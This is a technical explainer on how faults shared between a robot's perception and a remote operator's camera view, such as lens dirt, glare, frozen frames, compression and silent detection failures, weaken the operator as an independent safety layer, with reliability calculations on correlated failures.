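# Common-cause dependence between robot perception and the remote operator's view

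## What does a remote operator see, and what makes a safety layer independent?

A remote operator is a person who works away from a robot and monitors it, answers its requests for help or drives it. Robotaxi companies employ remote operators, as do makers of driverless trucks, delivery robots, humanoids and uncrewed aircraft. One reason to have them is that a person may catch the machine's errors. But the operator usually sees the robot's surroundings only through its cameras and other sensors. The robot's perception, meaning the sensors and software that estimate what is around it, uses those same sensors. A smear on a camera lens can therefore hide a child from both the software and the operator who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

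In safety engineering, a common cause is a single fault or condition that makes two protections fail together. How much a remote operator adds to safety depends heavily on how many of the robot's perception errors have causes that also impair the operator's view. Most of the public evidence comes from road vehicles, and makers of humanoids and delivery robots have published much less. Findings about a robotaxi traveling at 30 miles an hour may not apply to an 80-pound delivery robot on a pavement.

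### Monitoring, assisting and driving

*Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field for a UK government programme, found that the industry has never settled its vocabulary. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) provides a workable scheme that sorts the work by how much control the person has.

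In remote monitoring, a person watches and can do little beyond ordering an emergency stop. Starship says that a remote assistant constantly monitors its pavement delivery robots. In remote assistance, the robot requests help, the operator supplies information or advice, and the robot keeps control of its own motion. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a robotaxi reaches roadworks with an odd arrangement of cones, and a person confirms which lane the cones are meant to close. In remote driving, the operator moves the machine directly. 1X's household humanoid, NEO, works this way for harder chores. Fortune (2026) reported that an owner who wants it to clean the bathroom has to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset use its body and cameras. Owners schedule these sessions in what 1X calls "Expert Mode", according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote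 VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

Some real services fall between these categories. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey sent fourteen questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) answered that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks and cannot steer them. Tesla replied that its operators mostly assist, but as a last resort they may take over a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the company told Markey that nobody had yet used the tool outside training.

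The more important difference for safety is whether anyone is watching when the robot makes a mistake. The robot requests assistance only when its software detects some difficulty. In a silent perception failure, the robot does not recognise its error, so it sends no request and the operator never hears of it. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its agents do not watch cars to spot trouble, and that it did not design the requests to help avoid collisions in real time. About 70 agents are on duty at any moment for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles.

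Zoox is harder to classify. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, recorded the company's statement that its remote staff "will monitor the operation to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". In its letter to Markey, Zoox also uses the word "monitors", but adds that staff are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends them a request. "Monitoring" can mean glancing over a map of the fleet or watching live video from one car, and only someone watching the video might catch a silent failure.

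The robot's perception can still affect decisions when a remote operator is involved. Majstorović and colleagues describe several ways of dividing the work between operator and vehicle. In shared control, the operator has a steering wheel and pedals, but a controller on the vehicle overrides commands that would lead to a collision, and it needs a working list of nearby objects to do so. In waypoint guidance, the operator clicks points on a camera image or a map, and the vehicle plans its own way along them, around any obstacles its perception has found. In trajectory guidance, the operator sets both path and speed and takes over perception entirely. In a scheme by Feiler and Diermeyer, the operator corrects the perception itself by drawing a polygon around a suspect object so that the vehicle treats the area as free space or as an obstacle. The scheme is meant for phantom or doubtful objects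 that are holding the vehicle up. An object that the software never detected would not hold the vehicle up, so it would not prompt the operator to draw a polygon.

### From the scene to the screen

Light reflected from a pedestrian at the kerb passes through a protective cover and a lens, which focuses it on an image sensor. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, typically each behind a red, green or blue filter, and it measures how much light reaches each cell during the exposure. An image processor turns these raw measurements into an ordinary video frame. It fills in the colours that each cell did not measure, adjusts the brightness, compresses the range between deep shadow and oncoming headlights to fit the video format, and smooths out noise.

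In a common arrangement, the video splits into two paths around this point. The robot's perception software takes the full-quality frame on board and combines it with data from other sensors, such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The operator's copy travels over a mobile network. One high-definition camera running at 30 frames a second, with 12 bits for each pixel, produces about 750 megabits a second, and a robotaxi has many cameras, so an encoder on the vehicle compresses the video first. The encoder discards fine detail and stores most frames only as changes from other frames. The network adds delay and sometimes loses data. A computer at the operator's end decodes what arrives, and a monitor or headset displays it.

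```
scene → lens → sensor → image processing ─┬─→ perception software → planning → motion

│

└─→ compression → network → display → operator
```

The point where the camera signal splits between the robot's software and the operator determines which faults they share. Faults before the split, such as dirt on the lens or a bad exposure, affect both. A fault on the operator's branch affects only the operator, as when compression blurs a distant cyclist whom the software has detected correctly. A fault on the software's branch affects only the robot. If the software receives a clear image of a pedestrian but classifies the pedestrian as a shrub, the operator's picture is still good. The operator has the best chance of helping in this case, provided they are looking at the screen.

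Designers can also split the sensor data at other points. They can send raw data to the perception software and prepare a separate image for people, so that some image-processing faults affect only one of the two. They can also add a display built from the perception software's output, such as a computer-drawn scene of the objects the robot has detected. If the software misses a pedestrian, the operator sees empty road in the drawing where the pedestrian is standing. An operator with both a drawing and live video has two views with different weaknesses, so it matters a good deal which one they look at.

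Delay affects only the operator's branch. Waymo gave Senator Edward J. Markey median one-way figures of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Motional's video takes 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the operator, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by Markey's office. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds. This hardly matters when an operator is answering a question about cones for a stopped car, but when an operator is trying to catch an error as it happens, the delay adds to the time needed to notice and react.

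### What companies say their operators see

Waymo has published the fullest description of what remote operators see. Its agents can watch and rewind live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, and call up a three-dimensional graphic of what the car perceives around it. They can therefore see both the input to the perception software and its output. Zoox's letter describes a tool that lets staff "see what the ADS [automated driving system] sees, hears", along with the actions it intends to take. Zoox presumably meant this as reassurance, and the design is sensible for answering a vehicle's question, but it is worrying if the operator is supposed to give a second opinion on whether the vehicle has seen correctly.

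The other replies are less detailed. Motional gives its agents data from the exterior sensors and cameras but nothing from the cabin. Each request comes with some context and the vehicle's proposed plan, which the agent approves or replaces. May Mobility's agents likewise approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest alternatives. Tesla mentions video, audio and telemetry among the data that pass between car and operator. Aurora and Nuro wrote about training, fatigue and security but said little about what operators see on the screen.

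Outside road vehicles, the operator's view may be poorer by design, to protect privacy. Starship's robots carry twelve cameras, but a remote assistant gets only a lower-resolution feed, which the company obscures further to hide people's identities, according to *What can we help you with?*. The Jerusalem Post reported that NEO's maker, 1X, says its system can blur people so that the operator doesn't see them, and that owners can set no-go zones. These measures are reasonable in a home, but this kind of blur works only on people whom vision software has already detected, so the operator's own feed depends on a perception step. The blur also removes detail about people, whom an operator most needs to see when checking for safety.

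None of the seven companies told Senator Markey where the operator's video splits from the feed to the perception software, so an outsider can't work out which faults the robot and the operator share. Markey's fourteen questions cover driving licences, drug tests, cybersecurity and shift lengths, among other topics, but not what the operator sees. The replies also omit the video's resolution and frame rate, and whether an operator can switch off the robot's interpretation and look at the plain image. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators step in, and that Aurora and Tesla withheld latency figures. Without knowing how often operators step in, an outsider can't tell how often they are looking at all.

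### The safety driver's eyes

Companies usually test a vehicle with a safety driver on board before running it empty. The safety driver sits at the controls and takes over if something goes wrong. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues describe the job as continually observing both the vehicle's surroundings and its digital displays. The driver sees the surroundings directly through the windscreen, so a fault in a camera, an image processor or a network cannot change that view. The driver also feels the car brake and hears which side a horn comes from.

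Safety drivers get bored, look at their phones, or come to trust a machine that has been right for weeks. Remote operators lose attention too, and training, breaks and shorter shifts may help in both jobs. But a safety driver who looks up sees the scene with their own eyes, while a remote operator sees another frame from the robot's camera, so even an attentive operator will miss a pedestrian the camera did not record.

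Fog and low sun impair the safety driver's eyes as well as the robot's cameras, so the two are not fully independent. But faults inside the robot's own equipment cannot defeat both the robot's perception and the driver's view.

The British government's code of practice for trials allows a company to do without the on-board driver if it can show that a remote operator has the same level of oversight. In 2021, Kalaiyarasan and colleagues could not find any account of how a company would demonstrate this. The diagram above suggests that a remote operator who has only the robot's cameras does not have the same oversight as an on-board driver, however good the screens are.

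### Independence and common cause

A safety layer is a measure meant to prevent harm after another part of the system has failed. One example is an emergency brake that works when the main planner has crashed. A remote operator is another, if they can notice that the robot's perception is wrong and act in time.

Two layers are independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Suppose an operator, tested on a large sample of road scenes, misses 1 hazard in 20. If the operator is independent of the robot, the rate will still be 1 in 20 when the test contains only hazards that the robot has missed. If it rises to 1 in 2, the layers are dependent, and the 1 in 20 figure is a poor measure of protection on the road, because the operator matters most when the robot has already failed. A common cause is one possible reason for such a rise.

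A safety layer's independence is different from its competence. A mediocre safety driver may miss a lot but be no more likely to miss the robot's failures than anything else. A remote operator may catch nearly everything the camera shows and still be unable to help whenever the camera causes the failure.

Separate operations centres are not necessarily independent. Waymo runs four, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one goes down, another takes over its work. Zoox also has several centres, and gives a fire drill as an example of what they guard against. Tesla's staff in Palo Alto back up those in Austin. These arrangements protect against a power cut, a severed cable or an evacuated building, but not against a false picture, because every centre receives the same one. A second operator at the next desk may catch a lapse of attention by the first, but if the feed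 has frozen, both are looking at a frozen feed. A second computer that runs different software on the same images has the same limitation. When two operators or two computers rely on the same images, their agreement is no evidence that the images are right.

A safety layer's independence depends on where it gets its information, and can differ from one fault to the next. An operator may be nearly independent of the robot's classification errors but wholly dependent on its lens. In its letter to Markey, Nuro claims "multiple independent layers of protection", so that if one fails, others prevent harm. The letter lists technical controls, operating procedures and the monitoring and auditing of remote assistance, but does not show that these draw on different information. Waymo calls its remote assistance "a helpful safety redundancy". Motional is more cautious and says it does not use remote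 assistance as a failsafe.

Such claims should be settled in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK code requires one for trials. The United States has no federal performance standards for automated vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when their vehicles are safe enough (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). A US developer that counts the remote operator as a safety layer is therefore mostly assessing that claim itself.

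Companies also say that the vehicle checks the operator's advice and will reject it if it is bad. Zoox wrote that even when an operator's information is stale, the robotaxi will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". But the vehicle can check guidance only against its own perception. It can refuse a path through an obstacle that it has detected, but if it and the operator have both missed the obstacle because they had the same bad image, the path will pass the check. The safeguard has already let through at least one wrong answer in service, when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an operator had replied "No" to a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. Separate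 test results for the vehicle and the operator can't establish that unless someone has also measured how often the two are wrong about the same scene.

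## Which perception failures can mislead the robot and its operator together?

A fault that occurs before the video feed splits between the robot's software and the operator's screen usually misleads both the robot and the operator. A fault after the split usually misleads only one of them, with two exceptions. The operator's screen may show the robot's conclusions instead of the camera image, so an error in those conclusions can mislead the operator too. Under remote assistance, the operator may see nothing until the robot's software detects a difficulty and requests help, so the operator may never learn of a problem the software misses.

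Engineers more often sort faults by cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) groups camera, lidar and radar faults into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus "synergistic" faults in which several causes combine. It also provides 94 software routines that add such faults to recorded data. This grouping helps whoever repairs the sensor, but where the information is lost matters more for judging a remote operator. A cracked lens and a muddy one have different causes, but either can hide the same part of the picture from both the robot and the operator.

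### What the cameras never capture

Suppose a parked van hides a child who is about to step into the road. No light from the child reaches the camera, so neither the software nor the operator can find the child in the image, and a sharper screen or a faster network would not help. A blind spot has the same effect, because no camera points at where the child is standing. An operator who sees the van can infer that somebody may be behind it, but nothing on the screen marks the edge of a blind spot.

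*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes a blind region, which the perception system does not observe at all, from a missed detection, in which the system overlooks a single object. An operator watching the same cameras can notice some of the objects the system overlooks but cannot see what is in a blind region.

Dirt, glare, darkness and fog often destroy only part of the information. Mud on the cover in front of a lens blocks some light and scatters the rest. The cover is too close to be in focus, so the mud appears as a soft smear that can be mistaken for part of the scene. Strong sunlight can push a whole patch of the sensor's cells to their maximum reading, which erases any outline there. At night, too little light reaches the sensor to distinguish a dark coat from random noise. Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, so distant objects lose contrast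 first.

In all these conditions, the software and the operator may both miss the pedestrian, but the operator can often tell that the picture is bad. The perception software passes the planner a list of detected objects, and a dazzled camera may produce the same list as an empty street. An operator who can't see the pedestrian may therefore still have good reason to stop the robot. Stopping it is probably the most useful thing an operator can do about this kind of failure, but someone has to be watching to do it.

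The robot can react in the same way only if it has a separate check on image quality, and such checks are hard to build. According to *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), different people label the same dirt on a lens as different degrees of blockage, so a detector trained on their labels has no sharp boundary between those degrees to learn.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, is a prominent suspected case of a missing warning. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA later counted nine crashes and described the problem as the system failing to detect that reduced visibility had degraded it and failing to warn the driver. The investigation had grown to cover about 3.2 million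 vehicles when Electrek published *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The drivers could at least look through the windscreen, whereas a remote operator would have had only the degraded camera image and no warning.

A robot with lidar or radar may detect a pedestrian whom its cameras miss, because lidar supplies its own light and works in the dark, and radar copes fairly well with fog. The operator doesn't necessarily benefit. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) describes a set-up in which the remote station receives lidar data but does not display it to the operator. On a dark road the robot may then be right and the operator wrong, which is dangerous if the operator can overrule it. Even with these extra sensors, one cause can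 impair several at once. Possenti and colleagues list rain, snow, mud and insects as problems for cameras, lidar and radar, and a single splash from a puddle can hit more than one of them.

### Damage before the video splits

Even when the camera captures a pedestrian clearly, the electronics behind it may corrupt the image. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) points out that faults early in a perception pipeline propagate through the later stages. Faults that arise before the feed splits between the robot and the operator can affect the operator's view too.

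The simplest case is a frozen frame, where a component stops updating and the system keeps delivering the last image it holds. While the robot is moving, the software and the operator both have a good chance of noticing. The software can compare the still picture with the turning wheels, and the operator sees a speed reading above a scene that doesn't move. But operators do much of their work when the robot has stopped and sent them a question. A frozen picture of an empty crossing then looks the same as a live one, so the operator may approve the crossing based on an out-of-date image.

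The robot combines camera images, lidar points and its own motion by matching their timestamps, so wrong timestamps can make it misplace objects. If the camera's clock is off by a tenth of a second and a cyclist is crossing at 5 metres a second, the camera and lidar positions for the cyclist will differ by half a metre. The software may then create two cyclists or discard one. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) notes that camera pipelines are sensitive to timing mismatches between the image and the vehicle's motion. The operator's video can still look flawless, because every frame is real and in the right order. If the operator's console calculates the video delay from the same faulty timestamps, it will also show the wrong delay.

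A miscalibrated camera can mislead the robot without misleading an operator who watches plain video. The software needs the camera's exact direction to convert a position in the image into a position on the ground. If vibration or a knock turns the camera by one degree, the software misplaces a pedestrian 20 metres ahead by about 35 centimetres, perhaps enough to put someone on the kerb who is really in the road. The operator still sees the pedestrian in the road. But if the display also draws the robot's planned path over the video, the software positions that line with the same faulty calibration, and the operator may see a gap between the path and the pedestrian that doesn't exist. Possenti and colleagues regard slow drift as especially insidious because the system keeps operating while its sensors gradually fall out of agreement.

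Faults in the image processor can affect both the perception software and the operator's view. Possenti and colleagues describe failures that leave the picture blocky, noisy or wrongly coloured before it reaches the perception network. An operator will usually notice if the whole street turns green. An overactive noise filter is harder to spot because it can smooth away a faint figure and leave a clean picture of an empty pavement. Some designs send raw sensor data to the software and process a separate image for people, so this kind of fault affects only one of them.

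Faults can also combine. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a small lens crack that lets in moisture, so that the crack and the condensation together scatter light in changing patterns. They warn that such combinations can resemble ordinary variation in the scene and fail to trigger the thresholds of automatic fault detection. But they derived the combinations by pairing known single faults, so their list shows which combinations are possible, not how often they occur.

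### Damage on the way to the operator

After the split, the robot may have a good view while the operator has a poor one. In *SEG-JPEG*, Donnelly, Anderson and colleagues (2026) remotely drove an electric delivery vehicle around a university campus in Oxford over a public 4G network, with a safety driver on board. They limited the video to 500 kilobits a second, roughly what the network could carry where the signal was very poor. With H.264, a widely used video format, the picture tore and broke into blocks once the vehicle moved, and they judged it unusable.

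Most H.264 frames contain only changes from other frames. If some changes arrive late or not at all, the operator's computer applies the next ones to the wrong picture, and the errors build up. In a test on recorded street footage, Donnelly and colleagues found remnants of a walking pedestrian from an earlier frame and distortion covering people who were crossing the road. They judged the images by eye and did not measure how many pedestrians an operator would miss.

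Most damage of this sort visibly degrades the picture, so the operator has a reason to distrust it. A lost connection is even more obvious because the screen goes blank, so it doesn't mislead the operator about the road. It is still serious in remote driving because, as *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out, a vehicle with no automation of its own then has nothing on board that can safely continue the drive.

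Video that a generative model has repaired or produced may remove this warning. In one common design, an ordinary encoder compresses the video and a generative model restores the lost detail at the receiving end. *GVCC* (2026) instead uses a video generator as the codec itself, and the transmitted data steer the generator towards a picture. *Generative Video Compression* (2025) aims to shrink video to 0.01% of its original size, on the reasoning that reproducing every pixel is wasteful when the receiver needs only what is relevant to the task. That reasoning suits many uses, but an operator checking a robot's perception needs to see the pedestrian that no software has detected. A model that fills gaps with the most plausible content can replace a grey smudge at the edge of the road with clean tarmac.

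Live use at full quality may still be some time away. *Generative Latent Video Compression* (2025) could not process high-resolution video in real time and added a four-frame delay, though its developers expect further engineering to fix both problems.

Predicted video raises a related problem. Some researchers want to hide network delay by showing the operator an estimate of the present scene instead of an old frame. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested five publicly available video models on simulated driving. Each model had to generate the next eight frames, about half a second of driving. Some models used the previous nine frames, and others used only the last one.

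The most accurate model preserved the layout of the street but took about 3 seconds to produce each frame, while live video at 15 frames a second allows 67 milliseconds. The fastest model took 1.3 seconds a frame, and its output drifted away from the real street and, at low resolution, towards a generic scene. Another model kept the rough structure of the street, but its output drifted most visibly around moving vehicles and pedestrians, which an operator most needs to see. Khalil and Kwon used the published models without adapting them to driving, so better training and faster hardware could improve these results considerably.

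However fast it is computed, a prediction can draw only on frames that have already arrived. If a child steps out from behind a van during the delay, the child is not in those frames, and the predicted picture shows a clear road. Ordinary delayed video doesn't show the child either, but it accurately shows the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and an operator who knows about the delay can allow for it.

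### Objects that the software misreads

An operator can help most when the image is good but the software misreads it. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes two cases in simulated driving where a pedestrian detector labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. A person glancing at the same frame would probably have seen a pedestrian.

The robot may have no internal sign of this kind of error. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) covers cases where an object detector misses a person even though its internal signals look normal. The method compares those signals with a separate, more general vision model's interpretation of the image. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor compares the object lists of several different perception models within a safety zone that expands with the vehicle's speed, and excludes inconsistent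 results from the combined output. Both methods can catch misreadings, but neither can reveal a pedestrian whom dirt on a shared camera hides from every model.

All this depends on the operator seeing the image. A scene reconstructed only from the robot's detections leaves out whatever the software missed, so even a perfectly attentive operator would repeat the robot's mistake.

Actual designs often combine a drawn scene with video. Majstorović and colleagues describe Feiler and Diermeyer's scheme for correcting the robot's perception, in which the operator sees a three-dimensional scene built from the robot's object list and its map of occupied space, with video laid over it. The video may show the operator what the drawn scene lacks. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* that an operator needs the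 raw sensor data as well as the robot's model of its surroundings to correct that model.

The system that Donnelly and colleagues built to get around the torn video falls in between. Software on the vehicle detects road users and marks their outlines in a small greyscale image. The operator's console then colours people red, bicycles green and vehicles blue. A pedestrian whom the software misses is still in the picture, but only as a low-resolution grey shape that competes for the operator's attention with the people coloured red. Donnelly and colleagues sensibly chose a slower detection model because the fastest one made more errors, but what the operator notices still depends partly on the detector's quality.

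In the Oxford tests a person drove the vehicle, so a missed detection affected only that person's view. On a robot that uses the same detector to steer, a single miss would leave the pedestrian out of the planner's input and the red outline off the operator's screen. Whether operators also start to trust the colours more than their own eyes is a separate question about automation bias.

### When the robot never asks

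In remote assistance, the operator often isn't watching, and a silent perception failure gives the robot no reason to call them. The operator then has no chance to catch the failure, however good the picture would have been. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, warns that silent failures can bypass both human intuition and simple threshold alarms. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* lists a system's failure to seek help when it should among the pressing safety questions about remote assistants.

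Even an operator trained to never miss a pedestrian would catch none of the silent failures, because the operator doesn't see them. Better cameras don't help either, because even if the operator had a completely separate camera on a lamp post, the robot's software would still determine when they looked at it. Calculations of the remaining protection have to count these unseen cases as misses.

Published figures tend to omit failures that mislead both the robot and its operator. Brecht and colleagues reproduce an analysis of reports that companies filed in California for December 2020 to November 2021. Object detection was the largest cause of disengagements (occasions when the automated system was switched off), accounting for 708 of 2,629. They classed it as a cause that teleoperation can solve. But the reports include a detection error only if it led to a disengagement. Errors that nobody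 noticed are missing, so we can't tell from these figures how many a remote operator would have missed.

Yang and Wang tried to count unnoticed errors. They ran their pedestrian detector through 100 simulated scenes, which they made difficult with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke their safety requirement in 31 scenes and gave no sign of trouble in any of them. Because the scenes were deliberately hard and the detector was an older one, YOLOv4, this result doesn't estimate the failure rate on real roads. It does show that a detector can fail often without ever prompting a call for help.

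They also added a monitor, a small program that checks the detector's output against a written rule. Under this rule, once the detector has classified something as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, it must keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor caught 29 of the 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 easy scenes. It missed the two in which the detector had mistaken the pedestrian for another object, because the rule did not cover mistaken identity.

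A monitor like this could trigger a request for help, but a person would often have no time to respond. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the vehicle loses track of a stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 10 frames a second, those five misses would take half a second, which is too little time for an operator to open a video feed and work out what is happening. The robot must therefore slow down or stop before it asks for help.

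An operator who watches continuously doesn't depend on a request, but must notice the problem without an alarm. Research on drivers who supervise partly automated cars suggests this is hard. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites one experiment in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually, and another in which drivers busy with something else reacted more slowly when lane-keeping failed silently. Those drivers were in a car or simulator, so the findings may not carry over exactly to someone watching a screen in an office.

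In slow work, a robot can wait for an operator's approval after each step, which would be impractical for a robotaxi that constantly changes speed. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a bolt-tightening system that requires this approval whether or not the robot has detected a problem, so the operator's review doesn't depend on the robot detecting its own errors. The operator has a three-dimensional model of the workspace and live video from a camera on the robot's tool. The researchers simulated errors in the bolt's estimated position and did not test a real vision system, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bad camera image would have misled both the robot and the operator.

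### A pedestrian in low sun

In this invented example, a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement at 4 miles an hour, straight towards a low winter sun. Mud has dried on the cover of its front camera. A few metres ahead, a woman in a dark coat is crouching. The robot relies on cameras to detect people, and it calls a remote assistant when it needs one.

The sun is behind the woman, so the side of her that faces the robot is in shadow. The mud on the lens scatters sunlight, which puts a pale haze over the image. In the morning, with the sun behind the robot, the same mud may have been barely visible. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a set of driving images with artificial lens damage, reproduces this effect by making dirt more prominent where the image is bright. In the simulations of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which combined a low sun directly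 ahead with a tampered stop sign, small changes in the sun's height had a large effect on perception, so a lens that passed a check ten minutes ago may not be good enough now.

The sensor cells that face the sky saturate, so the camera shortens its exposure, which darkens the woman's coat further. The image processor then compresses the bright sky and the dark coat into the range of an ordinary video frame and smooths out noise, leaving only a faint dark shape half hidden by a smear. Later stages can't recover the lost detail, and this video goes to both the robot's software and the encoder.

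The software finds nothing it can confidently classify as a person, so the planner treats the pavement as empty and the robot keeps going. A similar failure occurred in Yang and Wang's simulation when a car turned into a low sun and glare saturated its camera for about 1.5 seconds. The detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, although the pedestrian was clearly visible before and after. The delivery robot covers about 2.7 metres in 1.5 seconds, which may be its entire distance from the person ahead.

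Their monitor caught the error because a pedestrian the system was already tracking vanished from its output. That rule may not protect the woman in the dark coat. If mud and sun have hidden her since she first came into range, the detector has never classified her as a pedestrian, so the rule never applies to her. No alarm sounds, the robot sends no request, and the remote assistant goes on helping another robot.

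An operator watching the video would find the woman even harder to see than she is in the original frame, because compression tends to discard faint, low-contrast detail first. The operator may miss her but still stop the robot because the picture looks washed out. Coloured outlines around detected objects won't help, because the detector missed her too. A reconstructed scene would be worse than the bad video, because it would show a crisp, empty pavement without the woman or the haze that might have made the operator suspicious.

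Small changes to the story could leave only the robot or only the operator misled. With a clean lens, the software might still miss an unusual crouching shape that the operator recognises at once. With a working radar, the robot might detect an obstacle and stop while the operator sees only glare. The robot's maker would learn very little from a safety test on a clear day about how this robot and its operator fail together at four o'clock in December.

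Unless otherwise noted, the table below covers cases where the operator is watching live video that splits from the robot's feed after image processing.

| Failure | Effect on the robot | Effect on the operator | Can either notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object hidden behind another | Misses it | Misses it | Both may see the obstruction and allow for it |
| Blind spot | Misses whatever is there | Misses whatever is there | Usually neither |
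| Dirt, glare, darkness or fog | May miss objects, unless lidar or radar helps | May miss objects | The operator often sees that the picture is poor; the robot needs a working image-quality check |
| Frozen frame | Acts on an old scene | Judges an old scene | Both may while moving; at a standstill it is hard |
| Wrong timestamp | Misplaces moving objects | Picture looks normal, but its age may be wrong | The robot may, by comparing sensors; the operator rarely |
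| Miscalibrated camera | Misplaces objects | Plain video is sound, but drawn paths are misplaced | The robot may, by comparing sensors; the operator may see lines that don't fit the scene |
| Faulty image processing | May miss or misread objects | Sees the same damaged picture | The operator notices gross damage but may miss subtle smoothing |
| Heavy compression or dropped frames | None directly | May miss or misplace objects | The operator usually sees the distortion |
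| AI-restored or predicted video | None directly | May see a plausible but false scene | Possibly neither |
| Software misreads a good image; operator has plain video | Misled | Has what is needed to see the error | The operator may |
| Software misreads a good image; operator has only a reconstructed scene | Misled | Misled | Usually neither |
| Silent perception failure in remote assistance, with nobody watching | Misled | Never sees the scene | Neither, unless a separate monitor raises an alarm |

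## How much protection is left when the two failures are linked?

Engineers often express the protection an operator provides as a risk reduction factor, which is the probability that the robot misses a hazard divided by the probability that the robot and the operator both miss it. If the robot misses 1 hazard in 100 and both miss 1 in 1,000, the operator reduces the risk tenfold. All the probabilities below assume a hazard is present, so they don't include false alarms.

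### Multiplying the two failure rates

The simplest calculation assumes the two failures are independent and multiplies their probabilities. The Intel engineer Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, applies it to a car that could drive on its cameras alone or on its radar and lidar alone. If each sensing system fails with probability p, both fail with probability p². Weast puts the chance that a human driver causes an injury crash at about 2 in 100,000 per hour of driving. Two sensing systems, each with that failure probability, would fail together with a probability of 4 in 10 billion, 50,000 times lower.

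Using two independent systems is attractive largely because it makes testing feasible. Weast wants dangerous sensing failures to be at least 10 million hours apart, and no test fleet could drive long enough to demonstrate that directly. With two independent systems, each needs to go only 10,000 hours between failures, because 10,000 times 10,000 is 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate 10,000 hours in a few months.

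A company that has tested its robot and its operators separately can multiply their miss rates, as Weast did for sensors, only if the two miss hazards independently. In that case, if the robot misses 3% of hazards and the operators miss 4%, both will miss 0.12%. Weast's two systems at least use different sensors, so mud on a camera leaves the radar working. But a remote operator usually sees through the robot's own camera, so mud on it can make both miss the same hazard.

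### Why the product is usually too low

Suppose that in a situation x, such as a foggy junction at dusk, the machine misses a hazard with probability pM(x) and the human with probability pH(x). Averaging over all the situations the robot meets, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the overall miss rates pM and pH. If the two miss hazards independently within each situation, then:

```
P(both miss) = pM · pH + cov(pM, pH)
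```

The first term is the product rule. The second is the covariance, which measures whether the two miss rates rise and fall together. In each situation, the robot's miss rate differs from its overall average by some amount, and so does the operator's. The covariance is the average, across situations, of the product of these two differences. It is positive if situations that are hard for the robot also tend to be hard for the operator.

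The robot's and the operator's failures can be linked even if neither influences the other. The failures may be independent when considered separately in fog and in clear conditions, yet still be dependent overall. If the robot has missed something, the scene is more likely to be foggy, so the operator is more likely to have missed it too.

Eckhardt and Lee studied this problem for software in the 1980s, when some engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. They defined an input's difficulty as the probability that a program picked at random from all those that programmers might have written fails on it. They proved that if difficulty varies between inputs, two programs will on average fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if the teams never communicate. The excess equals the variance of the difficulty. *Modelling software design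 diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the theory and gives a toy example with five inputs, in which a program fails with probability 0.0058. The product rule gives a joint failure probability of about 0.00003, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher.

Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases each. Joint failures were far more common than if the versions had failed independently. But groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, so dependence removed only part of the benefit of voting.

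Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed by two different methods, which turns the variance into a covariance. A covariance can be negative, and the pair then fails together less often than the product rule predicts. For a robot and its operator, that would mean the operator does better than usual on the scenes where the robot tends to fail. This could happen, since a lidar works in the dark and a person can recognise a crouching figure that a detector has never learned. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, and they concluded that engineers have to measure the dependence.

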